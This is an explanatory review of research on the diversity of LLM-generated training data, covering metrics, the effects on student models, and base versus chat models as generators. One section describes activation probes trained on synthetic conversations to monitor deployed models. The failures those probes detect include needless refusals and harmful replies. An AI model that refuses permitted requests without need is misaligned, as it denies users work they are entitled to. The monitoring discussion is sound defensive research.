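Sometimes differences in style matter more than differences in reasoning. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic conversations to train models that identify what a chatbot user wants, and found variety in writing style more useful than variety in topic. An embedding model trained to ignore style would miss most of the variety in style.

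### Comparison with a reference set

A set of maths problems padded with recipes and weather reports would have a high Vendi score. If a developer has a reference set of the kind of data they want, they can also check how closely the synthetic items resemble it. Wang and colleagues measure this resemblance, called fidelity, separately from diversity.

They start by embedding both datasets. For each synthetic item, they find the distance to the nearest reference item, and they call the average of these distances the nearest-neighbor cost, which can be written as $N$. Several synthetic items may share the same nearest neighbor. They then calculate the optimal transport cost $W$, which doesn't allow this kind of sharing. If the two datasets are the same size, $W$ is found by pairing every synthetic item with a different reference item so that the average distance is as small as possible. The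 scores are

$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance between two randomly chosen reference items. $W$ can't be smaller than $N$, because the pairing can at best match every item to its nearest neighbor. The gap between them is the extra cost of having to reach every part of the reference set, so it is large if the synthetic items crowd around only a few reference items.

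Multiplying the two scores adds the exponents, and $N$ cancels:

$$e^{-N/\kappa}\cdot e^{-(W-N)/\kappa} = e^{-W/\kappa}.$$

The product therefore depends only on $W$, the total distance between the datasets. The two scores split that distance into a part due to items that don't look right and a part due to poor coverage.

For example, suppose four reference problems lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that $\kappa = 1.25$. A collapsed generator writes four exact copies of the problem at 0. Its nearest-neighbor cost is 0, but its transport cost is $(0+1+2+3)/4 = 1.5$, so its fidelity is 1 and its diversity is $e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$. A second generator writes one problem beside each reference problem, 0.5 off the line. Both of its costs are 0.5, so its fidelity is $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$ and its diversity is 1.

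Wang and colleagues tested the scores on real text from academic papers and Wikipedia. They took ten collections of ten topics each and built datasets that covered between one and ten of the topics. The diversity score rose with the number of topics in all ten collections, while fidelity hardly changed. In their experiment with rewritten GSM8K problems, the diversity score closely tracked the accuracy of student models trained on the data.

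The result depends on the reference set. GPT-4.1's problems differ in style from the real GSM8K problems, so for that experiment Wang and colleagues used a synthetic reference set with one GPT-4.1 rewrite of each original problem. This isolates differences in the structure of the problems, but any habit GPT-4.1 shows in all of its rewrites can't lower the score. Developers with only a handful of real examples have no adequate reference set to compare with.

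### Judging one item at a time

Zhu and colleagues measure the quality of individual items with the indistinguishability rate. A judge model has to pick out the one synthetic item in a set with three real ones, and the rate is the share of synthetic items it misses. A judge that guesses at random will miss three in four, so a rate of about 75% means the judge can't tell synthetic items from real ones.

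Suppose a collapsed generator writes the same excellent bakery problem a thousand times. The judge sees only one copy at a time, next to three real problems, so it cannot detect the repetition, and the generator can score 75%. It could score even higher, because real datasets contain odd and clumsy items, and a judge that associates oddness with synthetic text may pick one of those instead. Sharpening pushes a generator toward typical text, so it could raise the indistinguishability rate while narrowing the dataset.

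A low rate can also be misleading if the judge has detected something harmless, such as a punctuation habit. Examples that look real may still be incorrect, such as a convincing maths problem with a wrong solution. The rate is most useful alongside a measure of diversity and, where possible, a check of the answers.

### Counting only acceptable outputs

Random strings of words would score very well on distinct-n, and broken or rambling answers can look diverse to an embedding model. This problem matters most when comparing base models with chat models, because base models make more mistakes. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only outputs good enough to use should count toward diversity. They call this measure effective semantic diversity.

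They tested the idea mainly on programs, where no embedding model or judge is necessary. Each of their 108 tasks describes an input, such as a list of datasets with four numbers each, and lets the model decide what to do with it. They ran every program on a set of test inputs. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every input, and two valid programs count as the same if they always return the same outputs. If a model writes $K$ programs for a task, its effective semantic diversity is

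$$\frac{\text{number of different behaviors among the valid programs}}{K}.$$

The comparison covered 19 models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families: base models, models fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and models that also had preference tuning (DPO or reinforcement learning). The results are effect sizes, which express the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A positive number means the second group scored higher, and values beyond 0.8 in either direction are conventionally considered large.

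| Comparison | Valid programs | Effective semantic diversity | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vs. preference-tuned | +1.34 | +1.29 | −2.29 |
| Base vs. demonstrations only | +1.37 | +1.36 | −0.42 |
| Demonstrations only vs. reinforcement learning | +3.19 | +2.49 | −2.29 |

The base models look far more diverse than the preference-tuned ones on the embedding measure, but the preference-tuned models wrote more programs that both worked and did something different from the others. Models trained only on demonstrations had about the same advantage over base models, so preference tuning isn't necessary to get this advantage.

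The tuned models did better because more of their programs worked. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, those from models trained with reinforcement learning were much less varied in behavior than those from models trained on demonstrations, with an effect size of −3.12. They measured this by the share of program pairs that behave differently, since the share of unique programs depends on how many programs there are. They didn't include base models in this comparison, so it doesn't show how base and tuned models differ when only valid programs are counted.

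The standard for validity was also low, since a program that ignores its input and always returns 1 would pass. In a second test with 100 creative writing prompts, preference-tuned models again had higher effective diversity than base models. But GPT-4.1-mini scored both the quality and the similarity of the stories. If it rates typical text higher, as human raters do, its scores would favor tuned models.

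Whether this is the right measure for training data depends on what limits the developer. Suppose that 30% of a base model's outputs are valid and spread evenly over 1,000 kinds, while 90% of a chat model's outputs are valid but cover only 200 kinds. The expected number of different kinds among the valid outputs is:

| Requests | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 259 | 198 |
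| 10,000 | 950 | 200 |

The chat model does much better at 32 requests, the number that Shypula and colleagues used, but the base model does much better at 10,000. The percentages are invented, and real models don't spread their outputs evenly. Even so, a few dozen outputs are too few to show which model is better for generating a large dataset.

If a developer has a reliable filter and can make only a fixed number of requests, the right measure is effective diversity, calculated for that number of requests. If requests are cheap and the developer wants 1,000 valid examples, diversity among the valid outputs matters more. In this example, 1,000 valid outputs would contain about 632 kinds from the base model and 199 from the chat model, but the base model would need three times as many requests to produce them. Without a filter, the invalid outputs also end up in the training data. Effective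 diversity doesn't count them, and it doesn't measure any harm they do to the student.

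## What repetitive data does to the model trained on it

Fine-tuning changes a student's weights in small steps. Each step lowers the student's loss on the examples it has just processed, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the desired answer. The step also changes the loss on everything else. Suppose a step of size $\eta$ on a training example $z$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The loss on some other example $z'$ then falls by about

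$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta).$$

Jung and colleagues based G-Vendi on this approximation. The dot product is large when the two gradients point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

A thousand rewrites of one maths problem have nearly parallel gradients, so training on each one changes the model in roughly the same way. The gradients also shrink as the model learns to solve the problem, so later rewrites add little. The model gets better at a kind of problem the generator never wrote only if that problem's gradient overlaps with those of problems in the dataset. Without that overlap, more training on the same data won't help.

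A student model trained on narrow data can also learn shortcuts. In one example that Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The rewrite has Ryan selling 8 packs of gum in September and twice as many in October. Both problems ask for the total. A student trained on hundreds of these can get every one right by scaling the first number and adding the two together. If a test problem asks how many more clips Natalia sold in April than in May, that rule gives 72 instead of 24. A more varied dataset would include problems on which the rule fails, and the loss on those would push the student toward a better rule.

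### From seven seed problems to seven hundred

The rewritten GSM8K datasets are a fairly clean test of this because Wang and colleagues kept them all nearly the same size. Seven of the datasets used between about 7 and 740 seed problems each. The eighth was the synthetic reference set, which had one rewrite of every training problem.

GPT-4.1 wrote all the problems at a temperature of 1.5, and GPT-5.4 changed the numbers in any problem whose answer was not a positive whole number. Wang and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.2-1B on each dataset for two epochs (passes through the data).

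Accuracy on the real GSM8K test rose with the number of seeds. Across the seven datasets, accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with the diversity score and −0.67 with fidelity. The correlation with fidelity is not statistically significant with so few datasets, but there is no sign that more realistic problems made up for the lack of variety. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama also improved with more seeds, although it did well even with few.

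Each of the seven datasets included its own seeds, so the broader ones also contained more real problems. That probably isn't why they worked better, since both students did better with the eighth dataset, which contained no real problems, than with GSM8K's own training set. This suggests that being synthetic didn't make the narrow datasets less effective. It doesn't prove that rewritten problems are better than real ones, because GPT-5's solutions may be clearer than the human-written ones.

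Each level had only one dataset, and with seven seeds the results depend heavily on which seven are used. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less certain than its direction.

A developer without a separate test set could easily miss the problem. Wang and colleagues set aside 200 random examples from each dataset to decide which version of the student to keep. In the narrowest dataset, those 200 are nearly all rewrites of the same seven problems, so a student could do very well on them and still fail most of the test set.

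### More data or more varied data

Across 300 training runs, Jung and colleagues found that greater diversity can make up for a smaller dataset. On benchmarks unlike the training data, students trained on 10,000 varied problems often beat students trained on 100,000 less varied ones, even though both sets came from the same pool. With 100,000 varied problems, a student could reach about 80% of the performance of one trained on the full pool of 1.5 million.

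Size mattered more on the test sets of GSM8K and MATH, which had supplied the seed examples. Very low diversity still hurt there, but above a G-Vendi score of about 40 (for sets of 100,000), more diversity didn't reliably help. The large effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which also used the GSM8K test, is consistent with this if their narrowest datasets were well below that level.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, were less positive about synthetic data. They had GPT-4o write training data for answering questions about long texts and for writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story. For each task, they built seven datasets of equal size. They made the question sets less diverse by replacing new questions with groups of five paraphrases, and the story sets less diverse by shortening the list of topics from 10,000 to as few as 20. They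 trained student models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured their loss on human-written examples.

The loss generally fell as diversity rose, but no synthetic dataset did as well as real data of the same size, not even the story sets with a higher distinct-5 score than the real stories. Those sets were varied partly because they were less like the real stories. The story sets' KL divergence from the real stories, a measure of how much two distributions differ, rose from 2.45 for the least diverse set to 3.02 for the most diverse. The question sets' divergence was never above about 0.01.

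The choice of score may explain much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who checked only final answers. A student that writes good story endings will still have a high loss if they are longer than the human ones, because the loss penalizes every departure from human wording and length. Zhu, Lin and colleagues' result shows that synthetic data makes a student write less like the people in the test set, but it is weaker evidence that the student is worse at the task.

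They also mixed real and synthetic data. When the total size of the dataset was fixed, replacing even 10% of the real examples with synthetic ones raised the loss. A more realistic case is a developer who has about 2,000 real examples and adds synthetic ones. For stories, this made the students gradually worse. For questions, the smallest student improved and the largest got worse, while the 1-billion-parameter student improved until synthetic data made up about 80% of the total.

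Zhu, Lin and colleagues think the new questions were so similar to the existing ones that adding them was like training for more epochs. The smallest student had not yet fitted the data, so it benefited from the extra training. The largest one overfitted, learning the particular examples at the expense of the general task. Its training loss dropped abruptly after each epoch, which fits this explanation.

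### Repetition in pretraining data

A student model in fine-tuning can draw on what it learned in pretraining. In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) studied pretraining itself, when a model has no earlier training to draw on. They pretrained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of real text plus synthetic textbook passages written by GPT-4o. The passages covered either 100,000 or 300,000 Wikipedia topics, with 10, 20 or 30 passages per topic.

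The resulting datasets ranged from 0.58 to 4.43 billion tokens, and Chen and colleagues repeated the smaller ones to bring each to 4.5 billion. Models trained on more topics usually did better on benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. More passages per topic helped at first, but then the gains stopped or reversed.

The comparison between topic counts is confounded by repetition, because the models saw the smallest dataset almost eight times and the largest about once. Datasets with more passages per topic also needed less repetition, so beyond some point a new passage on an old topic helped no more than repeating an old passage.

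A further test varied the weight given to 12.9 billion tokens of the most diverse synthetic data when training the smaller model. Accuracy generally improved as that weight rose to the equivalent of 20 billion tokens, and dropped sharply once the synthetic text outweighed the 34 billion tokens of real text. Combining the output of several generators helped slightly, and *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) suggests that it may also keep the trained model's own output from narrowing as much.

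As the pretraining data became more diverse, the smaller model's scores before fine-tuning soon leveled off, but its scores after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data kept rising. A developer who evaluates only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the harm from narrow data.

### Style and topic in intent classification

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found that some kinds of variety in training data help one model and hurt another. They trained models on intent classification, the task of identifying what a chatbot user wants, using conversations written by GPT-4.1-mini. They generated 1,000 conversations with each of four types of prompt, which specified details of the topic (such as the destination and the number of travelers), the user's writing style (such as slang, blunt commands or a few keywords), both, or neither.

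The two students were Llama-3.2-1B and DistilRoBERTa, a much smaller model used to classify text rather than write it. The tests came from a company's trip-planning chatbot and from SGD, a public collection of conversations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Student and test | Neither | Topic only | Style only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trip planning | 66.0 | 71.5 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
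| Llama, SGD | 74.8 | 76.6 | 78.1 | 77.4 |
| DistilRoBERTa, trip planning | 63.4 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa, SGD | 79.5 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 78.5 |

Varying the style helped in every row. Varying the topic helped Llama but lowered DistilRoBERTa's score by three to four points. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues note that topic details mostly add names and numbers, which carry little information about what the user wants. These may mislead a small classifier more easily than a large one, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, and the experiment covers only one task and one generator.

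Style probably matters because a model can use a uniform style as a shortcut. In a separate experiment, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic examples of every intent, then replaced the synthetic examples with human ones for all but two intents. The average F1 score, which combines how many cases the classifier finds with how often it is right, fell from 0.84 to 0.38 for those two intents. Their training examples were still synthetic, but they were now the only ones in the generator's style, so the classifier could rely on style and ignore meaning.

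A synthetic dataset that works well alone can fail when a developer combines it with human data, which is a risk for anyone who uses synthetic data only to fill in rare categories.

Diversity scores can fail to reflect these effects. On the trip-planning data, G-Vendi computed with DistilRoBERTa was higher for the topic-only conversations (9.36) than for those with neither kind of variety (9.21), but the DistilRoBERTa classifier trained on the topic-only data was worse.

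### When variety costs quality

Efforts to add variety can also damage the examples. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues generated plain conversations, then used a second model to rewrite the user's messages in a more human style. One version of the rewriter changed the user's intent in 7.4% of cases, which left those messages with the wrong label. On the trip-planning test, training on its output raised Llama's accuracy from 66.0% to 70.7% but lowered DistilRoBERTa's from 63.4% to 60.4%. Asking for a style in the original prompt worked better for both models.

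Even correct examples can be too varied for a weak student model. When Zhu, Lin and colleagues repeated their question-answering experiment with different amounts of data, the smallest student did worse as diversity rose, while the 1-billion-parameter student improved at first and then declined. The researchers suggest that small models already struggle with long texts, and that varied questions make the data even harder to fit.

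Covering irrelevant cases also has a downside. If the dataset's size is fixed, every example of a new kind replaces an example of an old one. This helps if the new kind will come up in use and the student has already had enough practice with the old one, but hurts if the new examples resemble nothing the student will have to do, as may have happened with some of the synthetic stories.

### Training data for safety monitors

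Gaps in training data matter more when the model being trained is a safety monitor. An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a conversation. Developers use probes as low-compute monitors for deployed models, and usually train them on synthetic conversations because real examples of what they want to detect are scarce.

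*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four generators wrote the training conversations from two prompts. The general prompt gave a definition of the property and an example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation the probe would face, and each request asked for one kind in turn. For instruction-following, these kinds included needless refusals, answers that contradict a document the user supplied, and replies that answer an earlier question again.

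The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over the four generators:

| What the probe detects | General prompt, 590 examples | Detailed prompt, 80 examples | Detailed prompt, 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
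| Instruction-following | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For high-stakes situations, 80 examples from the detailed prompt worked better than 590 from the general one, and for instruction-following they worked about as well. The detailed prompt made almost no difference for harmful replies, where the general prompt already worked well.

To separate how good a probe becomes from how quickly it learns, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the scores at different numbers of examples $n$:

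$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}.$$

The score starts near $L$ and approaches $U$, and $k$ sets how steep the rise is. At $n=m$, the half-gain size, the probe has made half of its total gain. The median $m$ was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction-following. The detailed prompt, which described the expected conversations, raised $U$ but had almost no effect on $m$. The probe therefore needed fewer examples to reach a given score, but about as many to make half of its total gain.

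Instruction-following needs more data because its kinds of conversation don't substitute for one another. For example, training a probe to spot needless refusals does little to help it spot replies that answer the wrong question. When a probe was trained and tested on a single kind of conversation, the half-gain size was only 7 to 11 examples for all three properties. When Checkervarty removed the tested kind from the training data, the other kinds still provided 95% of the gain for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only 67% for instruction-following. The instruction-following figure was 51% when the training conversations came from the same sources as the tests instead of being generated.

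A developer can estimate this effect before collecting any real conversations. Train a probe on one of $K$ kinds, test it on the others, and call its average AUROC $T$. Checkervarty's rule of thumb is that a mixed dataset needs

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a single kind. If the kinds substitute perfectly, $T=1$ and $R=1$. If they don't help one another at all, $T=0.5$ and $R=K$. For instruction-following, with six kinds and conversations from the test sources, $T$ was 0.59. The rule gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. It did worse with generated conversations, where it gave 3.0 and the measured value was 6.3.

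Checkervarty wrote the detailed prompt knowing how the test sets were built, an advantage most developers won't have. They have to guess what users will do, and the probe may be weakest on whatever they didn't anticipate.

### Which differences matter to which student

For a student model learning to solve maths problems, variety in the reasoning matters far more than variety in the setting. With 10,000 training examples, Jung and colleagues' seed-rich dataset gave an average score of 54.8 on unfamiliar benchmarks, against 38.2 for the persona-rich one. Increasing the persona-rich sample to 50,000 examples raised its score only to 42.1, so five times as much data made up for little of the missing variety in reasoning.

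An intent classifier can use anything that happens to go with a label in its training data as a shortcut, so the writing style needs to vary within each category. This seems to apply less to activation probes. Checkervarty removed the generated examples that were easiest to classify from their words alone, and it made no measurable difference. The instruction-following probe needed examples of each way a reply can go wrong.

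The effect of a student's size is less clear. The larger Llama model in Wang and colleagues' experiment did well with few seeds, while Chen and colleagues found that their larger model gained more from diversity. This may be because the Llama models had already learned a good deal of maths in pretraining, so a few seeds may have been enough to teach the larger one the answer format. Chen and colleagues trained their models from scratch, and a larger model can learn more from a varied dataset. If this explanation is right, narrow data is most harmful when it is the student's only source for a subject.

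## Base models as data generators

A developer whose chat model generates data with little diversity can instead give the underlying base model the beginning of a document to continue.

### Prompting a model that only continues text

The prompt usually contains a line of description and a few seed examples in a fixed format, and it ends where the next example should begin. Tags or headings mark the start and end of each example. The model tends to finish its own example with the same closing tag, and a program cuts the text there. Without a closing tag, the model may continue into another example or unrelated text.

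A base model continues the description in its prompt as part of a document rather than following it as an instruction. *EPSVEC* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with a heading that introduces several diverse examples written by people. Text under such a heading is more likely to be varied and to sound human.

### Why the output should be more varied

Pretraining penalizes a model for neglecting rare kinds of text. Suppose that 4% of the problems on human-written worksheets are about calendars, and a model gives calendar problems a probability of $q$. Its average loss on the choice between calendars and everything else is

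$$-0.04\ln q - 0.96\ln(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest at $q=0.04$, where it is about 0.168. It rises to 0.194 at $q=0.01$ and grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. The reward in preference tuning has no term that penalizes small $q$ in this way.

A base model may still not cover every kind of writing equally, because human writing is uneven and the prompt determines which part of it the model imitates. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on demonstrations. If one or two chat models wrote those demonstrations, the new model gets the lowest loss by reproducing their habits.

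### Typical failures

Base models are harder to control. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their output can drift away from the intended format or from basic attributes, so a prompt for negative reviews may produce some positive ones. Base models also copy phrases from the seed examples and make more mistakes. Zhu and colleagues show an example in which the base model wrote a faulty solution to a maths problem.

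Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that the base version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, solves 56% of GSM8K math problems on the first attempt, while a reasoning model built from it solves 93%. With 16 attempts, every model they tested found the right answer at least once for 94% to 97% of the problems. The base model can therefore usually reach the answer, but its individual solutions are unreliable. A developer can have a chat model write the solutions instead, or correct the base model's whole draft.

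The telecommunications study *Think Less, Label Better* (2025) generated question-and-answer pairs about troubleshooting with either a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model or an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model. The base model's questions had an average similarity of 0.35, against 0.65 for the chat model's, but most of its output failed an automatic quality check and very little was usable. The base model was the larger one, so its size is unlikely to explain the failures.

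### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

Zhu and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with its chat version. Each model generated 500 or 1,000 items per task from three seed examples. The table shows average embedding similarity, so lower numbers mean more varied data.

| Task | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths problems | 0.313 | 0.421 |
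| Emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Newsgroup messages | 0.162 | 0.256 |
| Predicting the output of code | 0.468 | 0.389 |

The base model's outputs were more varied on three of the four tasks, even though Zhu and colleagues sampled from it at a temperature of 0.7 and from the chat model at 1.0. The gap would probably have been larger at equal temperatures.

On the code task, the base model's output was less diverse than the chat model's because the base model kept repeating phrases from the three examples. This is a serious problem for a developer with little real data, since copies of the examples add almost nothing to a dataset.

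Off-topic text can lower the average similarity too. The newsgroup task is better evidence because the 20 possible discussion groups were known, and each model chose the group as well as writing the message. In 500 messages, the base model covered 19 groups and the chat model 14. A group that a model chose 5% of the time would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of never appearing in 500 messages. So the chat model must have given the six missing groups very low probabilities.

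The chat model usually had the higher indistinguishability rate, which is how often a judge took a model's items for real ones. Code was again the exception. The base model scored higher there because it copied phrases, which made its items look real but also lowered their diversity.

The more varied data seems to have been somewhat better for training. A 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model solved 22.5% of a sample of 500 GSM8K problems after training on the base model's problems and solutions, and 17.8% after training on the chat model's. With so small a sample, the gap of 4.7 points is a little under two standard errors, and chance could explain it. Training on GPT-4o's data gave 22.4%, so the base model's data did as well even with its mistakes uncorrected.

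### Film reviews

Banayeeanzade and colleagues wanted to create synthetic versions of private datasets without exposing anyone's data. In one test, they gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B a description of a film review, with no examples, and compared the output with real IMDb reviews.

The chat model's reviews had far fewer distinct three-word openings than the real ones. The share of new openings also fell quickly as it wrote more reviews, as expected from a small set of templates. A language model judge still rated the chat model's reviews as better written than the real ones.

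The chat model's reviews were also too easy to classify. A classifier trained on real reviews could tell the chat model's positive reviews from its negative ones almost perfectly, much better than it could with real reviews. People often mix praise with complaints. In a related test with reviews of businesses, one of the base model's reviews does this too, complaining about a greasy $27 steak and then calling the restaurant an excellent addition to the area, while a chat-written review of a garage is angry throughout.

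They also varied the prompt. MAUVE, the main score here, compares the distribution of the synthetic text with that of the real text, and a higher score means the two are closer. The last column gives the accuracy of a small classifier that was trained on the data and tested on real reviews.

| Source of the reviews | MAUVE | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, description only | 19.2 | 83.2% |
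| Base model, two fixed examples, not selected | 11.4 | 73.9% |
| Base model, two fixed examples, selected | 28.6 | 86.3% |
| Chat model, the same two selected examples | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| Base model, two real reviews, changed for each request | 61.3 | 87.4% |
| Real reviews | 89.3 | 90.7% |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues selected the fixed synthetic examples by matching each real review to the most similar synthetic candidate and keeping the candidates with the most matches. They added some random noise to protect privacy. Using two badly chosen examples gave worse results than using none. Changing the examples for each request helped much more, but requires a supply of real reviews.

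With the same two examples, the base model's reviews were much closer to the real ones than the chat model's, but the classifier trained on them was only about two points better. That accuracy advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations to push their output toward the real reviews. MAUVE was then 67.8 for the base model and 7.8 for the chat model, while classifier accuracy was 84.7% with the base model's reviews and 86.8% with the chat model's. A developer who only needs to separate positive from negative reviews may not need realistic data, since simple, clearly labeled examples can teach most of the distinction. Someone training a model to write reviews would have more reason to care about the gap in MAUVE.

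### Random numbers, games and poems

Post-training can make a model's answers less varied even when the task calls for unpredictability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four chat models built from each of them. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The chat models strongly favored 7, while the base models came much closer to an even spread. By a standard measure, most of the chat models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

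When West and Potts instead asked for ten numbers in a single response, three of the four larger chat models had a more even overall spread than their base model, because they avoided repeating numbers. A random list of ten numbers usually contains about three repeats, while the chat models' lists most often had none. Avoiding repeats makes the numbers less random, but it is useful for covering a list of possibilities.

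In a game of hide-and-seek, a model chose one of seven hiding places, and a program that knew the model's probabilities always searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would escape about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 75.5% of the time, and Meta's chat version escaped 31%. A model with only supervised fine-tuning escaped 53.1% of the time, so a large part of the drop in randomness came before preference tuning.

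West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. People's preferences had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest positive correlation with pleasantness (0.34). That fits with preference tuning favoring familiar text. However, each ranking included only five poems per model, and West and Potts looked at the top-ranked poems. The base model's median rank for preference was 10.5 out of 15, and a training dataset would include its average poems as well as its best ones.

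### Evidence that the narrowness starts in pretraining

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that base models already have the preferences that make chat models repetitive, and that post-training reveals and strengthens them.

They first measured similarity after each stage of post-training. Four models from the Olmo 3 and Llama-based Tülu 3 families each gave 50 answers to the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The average similarity was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and between 0.81 and 0.84 at the end of post-training. They conclude that most of the convergence happens before preference tuning.

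This is clearer for Olmo than for Tülu. In the Tülu models, DPO raised the average by about 0.09. Their scores after supervised fine-tuning, 0.71 and 0.73, are about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers that expressed different ideas, so they may not indicate much repetition. Fortier and colleagues left the base models out of this test because those models would have needed different prompts.

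One experiment tested base models directly with metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, using three prompts. The first introduced a metaphor and left the model to complete it. The second began with three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey. The third added "Sure! Happy to help." to the first prompt to imitate a chat assistant.

The simple prompt produced varied metaphors for time, from a rubber band to a worm. The other two prompts made the metaphors converge. With the assistant-style opening, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. The Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs, respectively.

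Time was again the most repetitive topic. On the other four, the Llama model's most common image accounted for between 21% and 51% of its metaphors. The average over all five was 44%, close to the 48% that Schaeffer and colleagues reported for newer chat models. The topics and counting methods differ, but a base model with the right prompt can apparently be about as repetitive as a chat model.

### Adding metaphors to the fine-tuning data

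Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can create a preference by training the Llama base model on 950 ordinary instruction examples and 30 metaphors. None of those metaphors used the five test topics or the images that later dominated. For most of the topics, the fine-tuned model still used particular images clearly more often than others. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the model's metaphors for that topic.

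They then added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the model's existing favorite image, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image still appeared in only 1% to 12% of the output. The model didn't adopt implausible images, such as time as a sandwich.

Fortier and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. The model learned to compare time to a sandwich when the data contained five to seven copies of the example. The same proportion of a dataset with two million examples would be more than 10,000 copies. Nobody would add that many by accident, but a generator that overuses a few ideas could easily repeat each of them thousands of times.

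The experiment was also limited to one kind of task, five topics and one base model, and its fine-tuning set was far smaller than those behind commercial chat models. Claude, a chat model, wrote the 30 metaphors, so they may have carried some of a chat model's style even without the tested images. Fortier and colleagues didn't trace the preferences to particular pretraining text, and in a preliminary check, an image's frequency in such text wasn't enough to predict whether it would dominate.

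Karouzos and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of fine-tuning data affects how much diversity a model loses. They measured the diversity of 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks at several stages of Olmo 3's training. Fine-tuning on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity in meaning. Further fine-tuning on data from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of what was lost. A change of data should not have restored so much if fine-tuning only revealed fixed preferences. However, the second dataset also removed the reasoning steps and added new kinds of task, so the wider range of sources may not explain the whole recovery.

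### How base models can be both repetitive and more varied

Zhu and colleagues also put examples in the prompt, which is one of the conditions that made base models converge in the metaphor tests. Yet their base model wrote more varied data than the chat model. The two results are compatible because a base model can produce some answers much more often than others and still be more varied than the chat model built from it. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the average distance in meaning between two answers was 0.32 for the base model and 0.11 or 0.12 for the finished models. The base model's Vendi score was only about 3.4 for 16 answers, but the finished models scored about 1.8.

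Errors account for some of that gap. When Karouzos and colleagues considered only correct programs on a set of simple programming tasks, 38% of the drop in diversity remained. On tasks with strict formatting instructions, 83% remained. The share of a base model's advantage that comes from errors therefore depends on the task. Shypula and colleagues' measure of effective diversity also addresses the problem of errors inflating diversity.

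Sharpening also requires a preference to start with, because raising equal probabilities to a power and rescaling them changes nothing. If a reference model picks a river 40% of the time and each of 60 other images 1% of the time, squaring and rescaling these probabilities raises the river to 96%. A base model with a mild preference can thus become a chat model that almost always writes the same thing. This calculation describes preference tuning, but supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect if its demonstrations are narrow or lead the model toward a conventional style of answer.

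A short opening in that style can be enough. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model has on average. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's whole output (a measure of its unpredictability) and $N$ is its length in tokens, the branching factor is

$$B = e^{H/N}.$$

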